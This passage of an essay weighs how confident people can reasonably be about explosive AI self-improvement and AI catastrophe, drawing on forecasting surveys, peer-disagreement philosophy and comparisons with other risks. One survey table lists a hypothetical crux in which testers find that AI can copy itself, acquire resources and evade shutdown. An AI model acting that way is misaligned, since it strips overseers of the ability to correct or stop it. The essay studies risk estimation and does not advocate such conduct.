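In *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, the post with his conjunctive argument, Kruel says he would not tell everyone to stop emitting carbon dioxide if the whole case for climate change consisted of essays by someone who had never studied the climate. Nor would he pay for a billion-dollar asteroid defence because somebody had reasoned that the Earth and the Moon are big rocks, so other big rocks might fall on us. He notes that scientists have much more than essays in both cases.

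Kruel also imagines a layman who has read a convincing blog post about particle accelerators but no safety studies. The layman might put the chance that an accelerator destroys the universe at 20%. Kruel says this estimate would be too high by many orders of magnitude, even if the layman had reasoned sensibly from what he knew. People who have read convincing posts about AI may be making the same mistake.

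One reader defended the 20%. If you have seen five fairly convincing arguments that something is dangerous, and one was right, 20% is a good estimate for the next one. That argument may turn out to be wrong, just as a coin with a 50% chance of heads may land tails.

This is right about what a probability is, but one in five seems much too high for arguments that the world is about to end. The layman could easily find out that people have made many such predictions and that the deadlines have passed. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would have survived to report a correct prediction. He could also find out that physicists had studied the question and agreed on the answer. Someone who looks up explosive self-improvement finds no such agreement, so she can't correct her estimate in the same way.

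A weak case for explosive self-improvement is a reason to give it some probability, but not necessarily 50%. Weak evidence leaves people close to their initial probability, so they still need a reason for choosing that one.

Kruel's conclusion was milder than his examples. He thought sound arguments could justify further attention and research, "but not much more". Another reader said that weak evidence of a problem was a good reason to set up a research institute. The two hardly disagree, because it takes much less evidence to justify paying for a few astronomers with a telescope than for a fleet of rockets.

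Kruel also worried about "Pascal's mugging", in which someone multiplies a tiny probability by such enormous stakes that the product seems to justify any demand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch without large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. This answers the objection about tiny probabilities, but it doesn't show that the claimed probabilities are right.

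### Five ideas outside AI

People's confidence in the five ideas below varies widely. For each, it helps to ask whether anyone has tested the theory behind it, whether past cases provide a base rate, how much experts agree, and what could prove the idea wrong.

Some people feared that particle accelerators could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the main reassurance, that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the Earth's atmosphere, on the Moon and elsewhere, many of them at higher energies. These collisions provide something close to a base rate, because there have been a vast number of them and no known disaster.

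A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, gives several reasons why any black holes made there shouldn't destroy the Earth. They should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. Even if they did lose their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have published no odds for such a disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, has spoken of a probability below $10^{-40}$.

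**Asteroid impact.** Craters show how often asteroids have hit the Earth and the Moon. Astronomers find new asteroids with telescopes and predict their paths using centuries-old mechanics. In 2008, they spotted a small asteroid and worked out when and where it would hit. It exploded over Sudan about twenty hours after they discovered it.

All this evidence supports a very low estimate of the risk. Ord and colleagues cite a probability of about one in a billion per year for a large impact, or one in ten million per century. Kruel's challenge blurs the distinction between having good evidence for a risk and the risk being probable. Explosive self-improvement by AI could be far more probable than an asteroid disaster, even though the asteroid estimate is far more reliable.

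**Climate sensitivity** is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979, a committee under the American meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, still gave that as the likely range. In 2021, it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

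The range stayed wide for so long because warming feeds on itself. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. Without feedback, a doubling would bring about 1.2 °C. With a total feedback of strength $f$, it brings

$$\frac{1.2}{1-f}\ \text{°C},$$

which has the same form as the formula for an AI research loop too weak to sustain itself. At 0.2 the warming is 1.5 °C, and at 0.73 it is about 4.5 °C. Scientists narrowed the range by combining evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, from warming since the nineteenth century, and from ancient climates. The range from 2.5 to 4 °C corresponds to a feedback between 0.52 and 0.70.

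It took more than forty years of measurements across the whole planet to narrow the uncertainty about one feedback to that range. Reasonable inputs to Cunningham and colleagues' formula put the strength of the AI loop anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2, and researchers have only just begun to measure it.

**The many-worlds interpretation.** Quantum mechanics is one of the best-tested theories in science, but physicists disagree about what it means. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. No feasible experiment distinguishes this interpretation from its main rivals, so the evidence for quantum mechanics doesn't favour many-worlds over them. When the journal *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers in 2025, about 15% preferred many-worlds and 36% the older Copenhagen interpretation. Only about a quarter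 thought their preferred interpretation was correct, rather than useful or adequate.

In an earlier post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Kruel complained that Yudkowsky's institute used both many-worlds and superhuman AI as foundations for further conclusions, though each was only an inference. Yudkowsky answered that the case for many-worlds was "nailed down with shocking solidity", and that an AI explosion was the conclusion of several separate arguments, not a premise.

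Yudkowsky may be right about many-worlds, but it can't give him a track record, since no experiment is likely to settle the matter. He also told Kruel to picture a world where people build AIs that improve themselves explosively and another where they build AIs that don't, and to ask which makes more sense. Looking at both sides is good advice, but the second world covers a great many futures. Treating it as a single picture is a little like thinking a lottery ticket is as likely to win as to lose because those are the only two outcomes.

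**P ≠ NP** is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. For example, a completed sudoku is quick to check, but a very large one seems to take enormously long to solve. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but in polls by the computer scientist William Gasarch, the share of respondents who believed it rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among those who had thought about it most, the share in 2019 was about 99%.

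Their confidence comes largely from the failure to find a fast method for any of thousands of practical problems in NP. These problems are linked, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Researchers in many fields have looked for one for half a century, with fame and a million-dollar prize as incentives. Kruel was therefore wrong if he meant that only measurement can justify confidence. Many serious but failed attempts to refute an argument can also justify confidence in it.

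### Where the AI claims stand

The table compares the two AI claims with the five ideas. The first two rows state the reassuring version, since that is the version people are confident about.

| Idea | Tested theory | Base rate | Expert agreement | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators won't destroy the Earth | Mostly | Cosmic-ray collisions | Nearly complete | A disaster |
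| No large asteroid will hit this century | Yes | Craters, sky surveys | Nearly complete | Finding one on course |
| Doubling carbon dioxide brings 2.5 to 4 °C | Mostly | Past climates | Strong | Warming well outside the range |
| Many-worlds | Yes, but rivals predict the same | None | About 15% prefer it | Probably no feasible experiment |
| P ≠ NP | No proof | Decades of failed searches | 88% | A proof or a fast method |
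| AI will improve itself explosively | Growth models with little data | Depends on the precedent | None | A loop that levels off, if the prediction has a date |
| AI will cause a permanent catastrophe | Informal arguments | None | None | Long safe use of superhuman AI |

The debate over explosive self-improvement most resembles the early debate over climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In both cases, researchers know that a feedback exists and have a plausible account of how it works, but the first measurements are compatible with either a modest effect or a huge one. Someone in 1979 could not reasonably have been 95% sure, or only 1% sure, that climate sensitivity was above 3 °C. The comparison is imperfect because physicists were already sure that carbon dioxide would warm the planet somewhat, while an AI feedback loop may never sustain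 itself.

The explosion argument has had serious critics since 2008, and they have found real gaps in it, whereas people looking for a fast method that would disprove P ≠ NP have found none. The gaps include Good's unsupported claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and Chalmers's thesis that more intelligent designers make proportionally more intelligent machines. Advocates have partly filled the gaps by estimating how strong the self-improvement loop is, and critics haven't found a fatal one. Neither side can claim that its case has survived as well as P ≠ NP has.

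A prediction of catastrophe is harder to refute than a prediction of explosive self-improvement. If AI reaches superhuman ability and nothing terrible happens for ten years, a pessimist can still say that it will happen later. Surveys show no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave human extinction or similarly severe and lasting disempowerment a median probability of 10% and a mean of about 18%.

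### An explosion and a catastrophe are different events

People often discuss these two claims as one. Kruel did so when he treated the probability of an explosion as an upper limit on the risk from AI. That limit holds only for disasters that need an explosion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that less powerful AI might also endanger humanity. For instance, companies and armies might hand over more and more decisions to AI for decades until nobody could take them back, or someone might use AI to design a pathogen.

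The total risk has two parts:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{catastrophe if explosion}) \times P(\text{explosion}) + P(\text{catastrophe if none}) \times P(\text{none}).$$

The following people and their numbers are invented.

| | Explosion | Catastrophe if explosion | Catastrophe if none | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic who worries about AI anyway | 1% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Undecided person | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
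| Advocate who dreads an explosion | 60% | 50% | 5% | 32% |
| Advocate who welcomes one | 60% | 5% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Skeptic who doesn't worry | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

About nine-tenths of the worried skeptic's risk comes from futures without an explosion, so ruling one out would lower her total only from 5.5% to 5%. She is more worried than the advocate who welcomes an explosion, although he thinks an explosion is sixty times as likely as she does. Real people hold similar combinations of views. Hanson reportedly put the risk from AI of all kinds above the "under 1%" he gave to a takeover by one exploding system, and Carlsmith's six premises don't include an explosion.

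Doubt about the explosion still matters a good deal to anyone who thinks it dangerous. If the undecided person came to agree with the skeptics about the explosion, she would lower her estimate of the total risk from 14% to 5.5%. Each percentage point she subtracts from the probability of an explosion lowers the total by 0.45 points, because she puts the risk at 50% with an explosion and 5% without one.

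The 5% risk of catastrophe without an explosion has to be justified separately, and it averages over very different futures. Suppose that in that case AI is equally likely to gradually surpass people or to stall below them. If the risk of catastrophe is 9% in the first future and 1% in the second, the average is 5%. A skeptic who expects AI to stall soon should put the risk of catastrophe lower than one who expects steady progress, even if both put the chance of an explosion at 1%.

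### How often confident people are wrong

Psychologists have tested people's confidence with true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Participants who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time. Those who put their chance of error at one in 100,000 were wrong about 15% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million, about 5%. In one experiment on estimating numbers, participants chose ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the right number, but about 40% of the ranges missed it.

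Someone with a credence of 1% in an explosion is 99% sure that it won't happen. She shouldn't necessarily expect to be wrong a fifth of the time, because a quiz question has two answers that both look plausible, whereas someone doubting a dramatic prediction may be betting against one future among many. Anyone can be 99.999% sure that a particular lottery ticket will lose, because we know how the draw works and how many tickets there are. A skeptic could claim something similar if she had a list of a hundred comparable predictions of which only one came true. But she would have to decide which predictions are comparable, which again means choosing a reference class.

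Large groups of forecasters do much better than people in quizzes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The analysis found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

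### How forecasts about AI have fared

The best early record of predictions comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened on the 38 questions decided so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress AI went on to make.

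| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, especially the superforecasters. The four results seem to justify multiplying the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI by three or four. The factor would be about 65 if the results were independent, but they probably all reflect language models improving faster than people expected.

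The forecasters also erred in the opposite direction, by expecting too much progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the existing trend. These simple predictions did well partly because many questions asked about improbable events, which didn't happen. Their success gives skeptics some support, since an explosion would be a sharp break from trend.

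AI continued to exceed expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's later panels, though by varying margins. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems, and that other models had already solved three of them in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the jump was less impressive than it looks in percentages.

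The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert predicted that the longest tasks AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours long. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. Panellists who had also answered nine months earlier expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had before, and the superforecasters revised their answers about twice as much as the experts.

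Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
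| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted several test scores closely, but their forecasts were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the results about as accurately as those who expected them later, so we can't use accuracy on test scores to decide whose long-term view to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation in its tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and views on existential risk.

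Todd scored the predictions of a wider group, including himself, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the last eighteen months of progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

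Forecasters have misjudged even AI's progress at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2025, reports that Nate Silver predicted AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. By July 2026, the leading systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The margins of error overlap, and the test doesn't cover all of forecasting, but Cowen's estimate looks much better than Silver's.

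This record is a good reason to distrust low confidence in an explosion if that confidence depends on AI progress being slow. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, because AI exceeded most of these forecasts while people still did most of the research. No result has yet tested whether a loop of AI self-improvement can sustain itself. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that comes closer to testing this. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI reached certain hypothetical results. Once AI reaches one of those results, researchers can check which forecasters understood the mechanism.

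A forecaster's record on AI capabilities is even weaker evidence of how well they can forecast catastrophe. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who did well by extending technical trends have done much worse on politics, economics and culture, which increasingly shape how AI will go. The probability of catastrophe depends heavily on what governments and companies will do, so a forecaster with an excellent record on test scores may have no special skill at estimating it.

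### Allowing for a flawed argument

People can also be overconfident because they take their own argument for granted. Ord and colleagues point out that when an expert calculates a probability, the result is the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ if sound}) \times P(\text{sound}) + P(X \text{ if unsound}) \times P(\text{unsound}).$$

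Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Mangano's $10^{-40}$ has the same weakness, because nobody can be that sure an argument is sound.

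A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not unreasonably high. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in top journals do, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also describe a flaw in the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator. The report relied on an analysis that put the chance of a disaster from "strange matter", which might convert everything it touched into more of itself, below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about thirty steps, so even a 0.01% chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. It did contain an error, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.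 The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction, which happened to give an even lower risk.

Like Sempere's doubts about vague concepts, the correction lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones. Suppose an advocate has an argument that gives an explosion a 95% chance. She thinks it is 70% likely to be sound, and without it she would say 10%. Her credence should be

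$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10 \approx 70\%.$$

Suppose a skeptic's argument gives 1%, he thinks it is 80% likely to be sound, and without it he would say 30%. His credence should be

$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.30 \approx 7\%.$$

Almost nine-tenths of the skeptic's 7% comes from the possibility that his argument is unsound. He would have to be about 97% sure the argument was sound to keep his estimate below 2%, and the advocate would have to be about 94% sure of hers to stay above 90%. The correction would move someone whose argument gives 20% only to 22%, using the skeptic's other numbers.

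A flaw in an argument doesn't make its conclusion false, so the advocate and the skeptic should estimate the last number in each sum as carefully as the first. If someone refutes the skeptic's case about diminishing returns, the skeptic should go back to what he would have thought without it. Here the advocate falls back on 10% and the skeptic on 30%. They could usefully compare their reasons for these numbers, because neither number depends on the argument they usually quarrel about.

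Ord and colleagues suggest estimating whether an argument is sound by considering its theory, its model and its calculations separately. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at only 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day didn't include radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction of one kind of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric.

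The same division works for a calculation of the AI research loop. The theory is that the growth of ideas depends on research effort in a fairly stable way. The model reduces this to a few elasticities, and the calculation puts numbers on them. Someone who is 90% confident in the theory, 80% confident in the model if the theory is adequate, and 98% confident in the calculation should think the whole argument is about 71% likely to be sound. The model looks like the weakest part, because it may not hold when AI labour grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays fixed.

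Independent arguments reduce the correction, which is why the layers in the Large Hadron Collider study are so valuable. If the skeptic had two separate arguments that each gave 1%, and each was 80% likely to be sound whether or not the other was, both would fail only 4% of the time. His credence would be about 2%. But diminishing returns and scarce computing power are less independent than they look. Both arguments assume that AI can't find a much more efficient way of doing research, so both may fail if it can.

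It is also easy to apply the correction twice. An advocate who has already lowered her estimate from 95% to 70% because she might be wrong shouldn't then multiply the 70% by her chance of being right. The formula could also be a poor guide to these cases. Ord and colleagues consider this objection and answer that even if their method had a 90% chance of being mistaken, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still be about a hundred times too low. If the skeptic at 1% gave the correction an even chance of applying, his estimate would still rise to about 4%.

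## Taking account of informed people who disagree

Someone can make all these corrections, arrive at 1%, and still meet people who know the same facts and say 50%. Neither side can find a mistake in the other's reasoning that would explain the fiftyfold difference. Ignoring them seems arrogant, but if she adopts the average opinion, her estimate will depend on whom she happens to have met.

### What a peer's opinion is worth

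The philosopher David Christensen describes two friends splitting a restaurant bill. Both do the sum in their heads, and in the past they have been right equally often. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Adam Elga, another philosopher, has a general rule for such cases. He thinks you should rely on the estimate you would have made, before hearing your friend's answer, of who would probably be right if you disagreed. If you would have said you were both equally likely to be right, you should still think so after you disagree, even though your own sum looks correct to you.

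Thomas Kelly, also a philosopher, objects that this leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while her equally able friend misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, which gives the mistake as much weight as the correct reading. Kelly accepts that a friend's opinion is some evidence, but he argues that the original evidence still counts, so the person who read it correctly should move less than her friend.

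Kelly seems right about what the evidence supports, but his view is hard to follow as advice, because someone who misread the evidence also thinks she read it correctly. Elga's rule is easier to follow, though it applies only to people you would have considered equally reliable before the disagreement. It also lets you dismiss absurd answers. If one friend says that each of them owes $450 for two pizzas, the other can assume he misplaced a decimal point. A skeptic may think a 50% probability of an explosion is similarly absurd, and an advocate may think the same of 1%. But the friend can recognize the error because people know roughly what a pizza costs, and nobody has comparable experience with intelligence explosions.

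The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people must end with identical credences if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's credences and rationality, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains. A prior is the credence someone has before seeing the evidence. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

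When two people keep disagreeing, at least one of Aumann's assumptions is false. Many critics doubt that real people have identical priors, and skeptics and advocates of an AI explosion almost certainly don't. A prior for an explosion depends largely on the choice of precedents, and the two sides favoured different ones long before they had any data on AI research. The theorem doesn't show which side should change its estimate.

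Yudkowsky drew a more practical lesson in a December 2008 post, *The Mechanics of Disagreement*. If you know that someone handles evidence well, her credence is evidence too. Suppose you have seen something that makes you 80% sure that a fair coin landed heads. You tell a perfectly rational friend who has separate evidence, and she replies that she now gives heads 25%. Your evidence favoured heads by 4 to 1 and her final odds are 3 to 1 for tails, so her own evidence must have favoured tails by 12 to 1, and you should adopt her 25%.

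Combining separate evidence can also justify an estimate more extreme than either person's. If two forecasters start at 5% and separate discoveries raise each of them to 20%, someone who knows about both discoveries should estimate 54%. If both forecasters reached 20% by reading the same essay, her estimate should stay at 20%. People who argue about explosive self-improvement have mostly read the same things, so a second advocate or skeptic usually adds much less than the first.

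### Why Hanson and Yudkowsky stayed apart

Hanson had published work on Aumann's theorem, and Yudkowsky knew it well. Hanson and Tyler Cowen had also argued that people typically keep disagreeing because they rate their own judgement above other people's without good reason. Yet Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed widely after months of discussion.

An early exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate gives some idea of why. Hanson listed fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, such as information leaks and the number of competitors. Yudkowsky first objected to the word "friendliness" in the title, because he used it to mean something else, and Hanson reworded a sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor and suggested more, many of which Hanson added.

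Yudkowsky added "recursivity" to the list of factors, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it, and that he didn't see why AIs would build on their early wins more than human teams do. But Yudkowsky gave most of his attention to a few factors, and recursivity was one of them. So they could agree on nearly the whole list and still expect very different futures.

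In *True Sources of Disagreement*, another post from that December, Yudkowsky wrote that the hard part of settling such a dispute is finding out why each person believes what he does. He had spent a walk asking himself why he thought AI depended on a few large insights, and Hanson could hardly have done that for him. He guessed that Hanson's economic models treated artificial minds as much like people, but cheaper and more numerous, without modeling their inner workings. Hanson distrusted concepts that only Yudkowsky and a few others had used.

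Each of them therefore had a reason to think the other unreliable on this particular question. Elga describes something similar in disputes about abortion, where opponents usually disagree about many connected questions too. Each thinks the other has been wrong repeatedly, so neither accepts the other as a peer. Under Elga's rule, they then have to revise their views very little.

That is convenient for both sides, but Christensen argues that a reason for discounting someone should be independent of the argument in dispute. Yudkowsky could discount Hanson's view if Hanson had a poor record of predictions about software, but not because Hanson fails to see how powerful recursion is. Likewise, Hanson could discount Yudkowsky's view for errors in other fields, but not for believing in foom. This standard rules out most of the reasons skeptics and advocates have for discounting each other.

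### Eight weeks of discussion

One obvious remedy is to have people talk to each other for longer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023 between eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute released the results in March 2024. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts in some field. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is different from whether AI will improve itself explosively, but the two groups divided in a similar way.

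The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarize the other's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Afterwards, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' had fallen from 25% to 20%.

Even that overstates the effect of the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4's release. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The groups could summarize each other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

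In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents often don't change their minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they hadn't, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what future events would change people's minds. The table gives the median answers to a few of their questions. The events would have to happen by 2030, except the last, which could happen as late as 2070.

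| Event | Chance of it: concerned | Chance of it: skeptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens, and if not: concerned | The same: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI writes AI" | 10% | 2% | 30%, 21% | 0.21%, 0.10% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
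| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 43% | 2% | 26%, 20% | 0.50%, 0.10% |

The first event is closest to recursive self-improvement, but it would do little to resolve the disagreement. The skeptics would double their estimate, but only to 0.21%, while the concerned group would raise theirs to 30%. Their estimates would be further apart in percentage points, though slightly closer as a ratio.

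The second event was among the best cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it happens would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. The skeptics would raise their estimate tenfold if it happened, because they wanted to see dangerous behaviour before trusting arguments about it, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

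Of the events that could happen before 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. If the named safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group would put the risk at 6%, and the skeptics wouldn't change their estimate. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. It also means that two groups can disagree for years even though everyone in them defers to people they respect.

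The groups were much closer about the longer run. Both thought that AI would probably surpass people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. By contrast, their final estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150. The thousand-year question covers more kinds of harm as well as more time, so we can't tell how much each difference narrowed the gap.

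The remaining disagreement was mostly about speed. The median forecast for when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Explosive self-improvement is a claim about how fast AI will improve, so the two groups' agreement about the next thousand years gives it little support.

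### Where forecasters disagree about automated research

People also interpret the same news about AI research in opposite ways. *When AI Builds AI* is a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, on a workshop it held in July 2025. It says that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

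In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey to find out what result would settle this disagreement. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold before 2029, meaning that within some two-year period, computing power and better algorithms would together improve AI as much as they had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%.

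They then had to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, so the two groups almost agreed, though both still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. Excellent scores on research tasks lasting a day would have changed both groups' forecasts little, partly because many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

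The two groups remained far apart on what an acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they supposed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but this did not close the gap. Experts tended to assume that such an acceleration meant AI with general human ability, while superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects.

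Replacing one or two of the eighteen participants could have changed these medians considerably. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that participants' answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the pilot identified a result that could bring the two groups closer together on accelerating research, while Rosenberg and colleagues could not find one that would do so on catastrophe.

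### Who takes part, and why

These studies did not sample informed people at random. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The size of the gap between the groups is therefore partly a result of the design.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sought a wider range of views for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

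Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, such as a shortage of computing power or data. At least eleven must have both named the risk and expressed these doubts, so considering automated AI research a grave risk doesn't imply expecting explosive growth.

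The researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research. The academics were more divided and more often saw major obstacles, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. Each side could attribute the other's opinion to incentives. Companies need money from investors, who like to hear about rapid progress, and people convinced of it tend to leave universities to join them. Academics build careers on criticism, and one participant said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

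Company researchers also see unreleased models and have watched several confident objections fail, which is a good reason to listen to them. But if investors reward optimism and colleagues share it, the researchers might sound just as confident without that experience. Field and colleagues can't separate these explanations for the researchers' confidence with 25 interviews. One author developed the interview categories alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

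Of the 182 people invited to be interviewed, 157 did not take part. People who think the subject is silly may be less willing to spend an hour on it. If 30% of those 157 would have called automated research one of the gravest risks, the figure for everyone invited would be 37%, compared with 80% among those interviewed.

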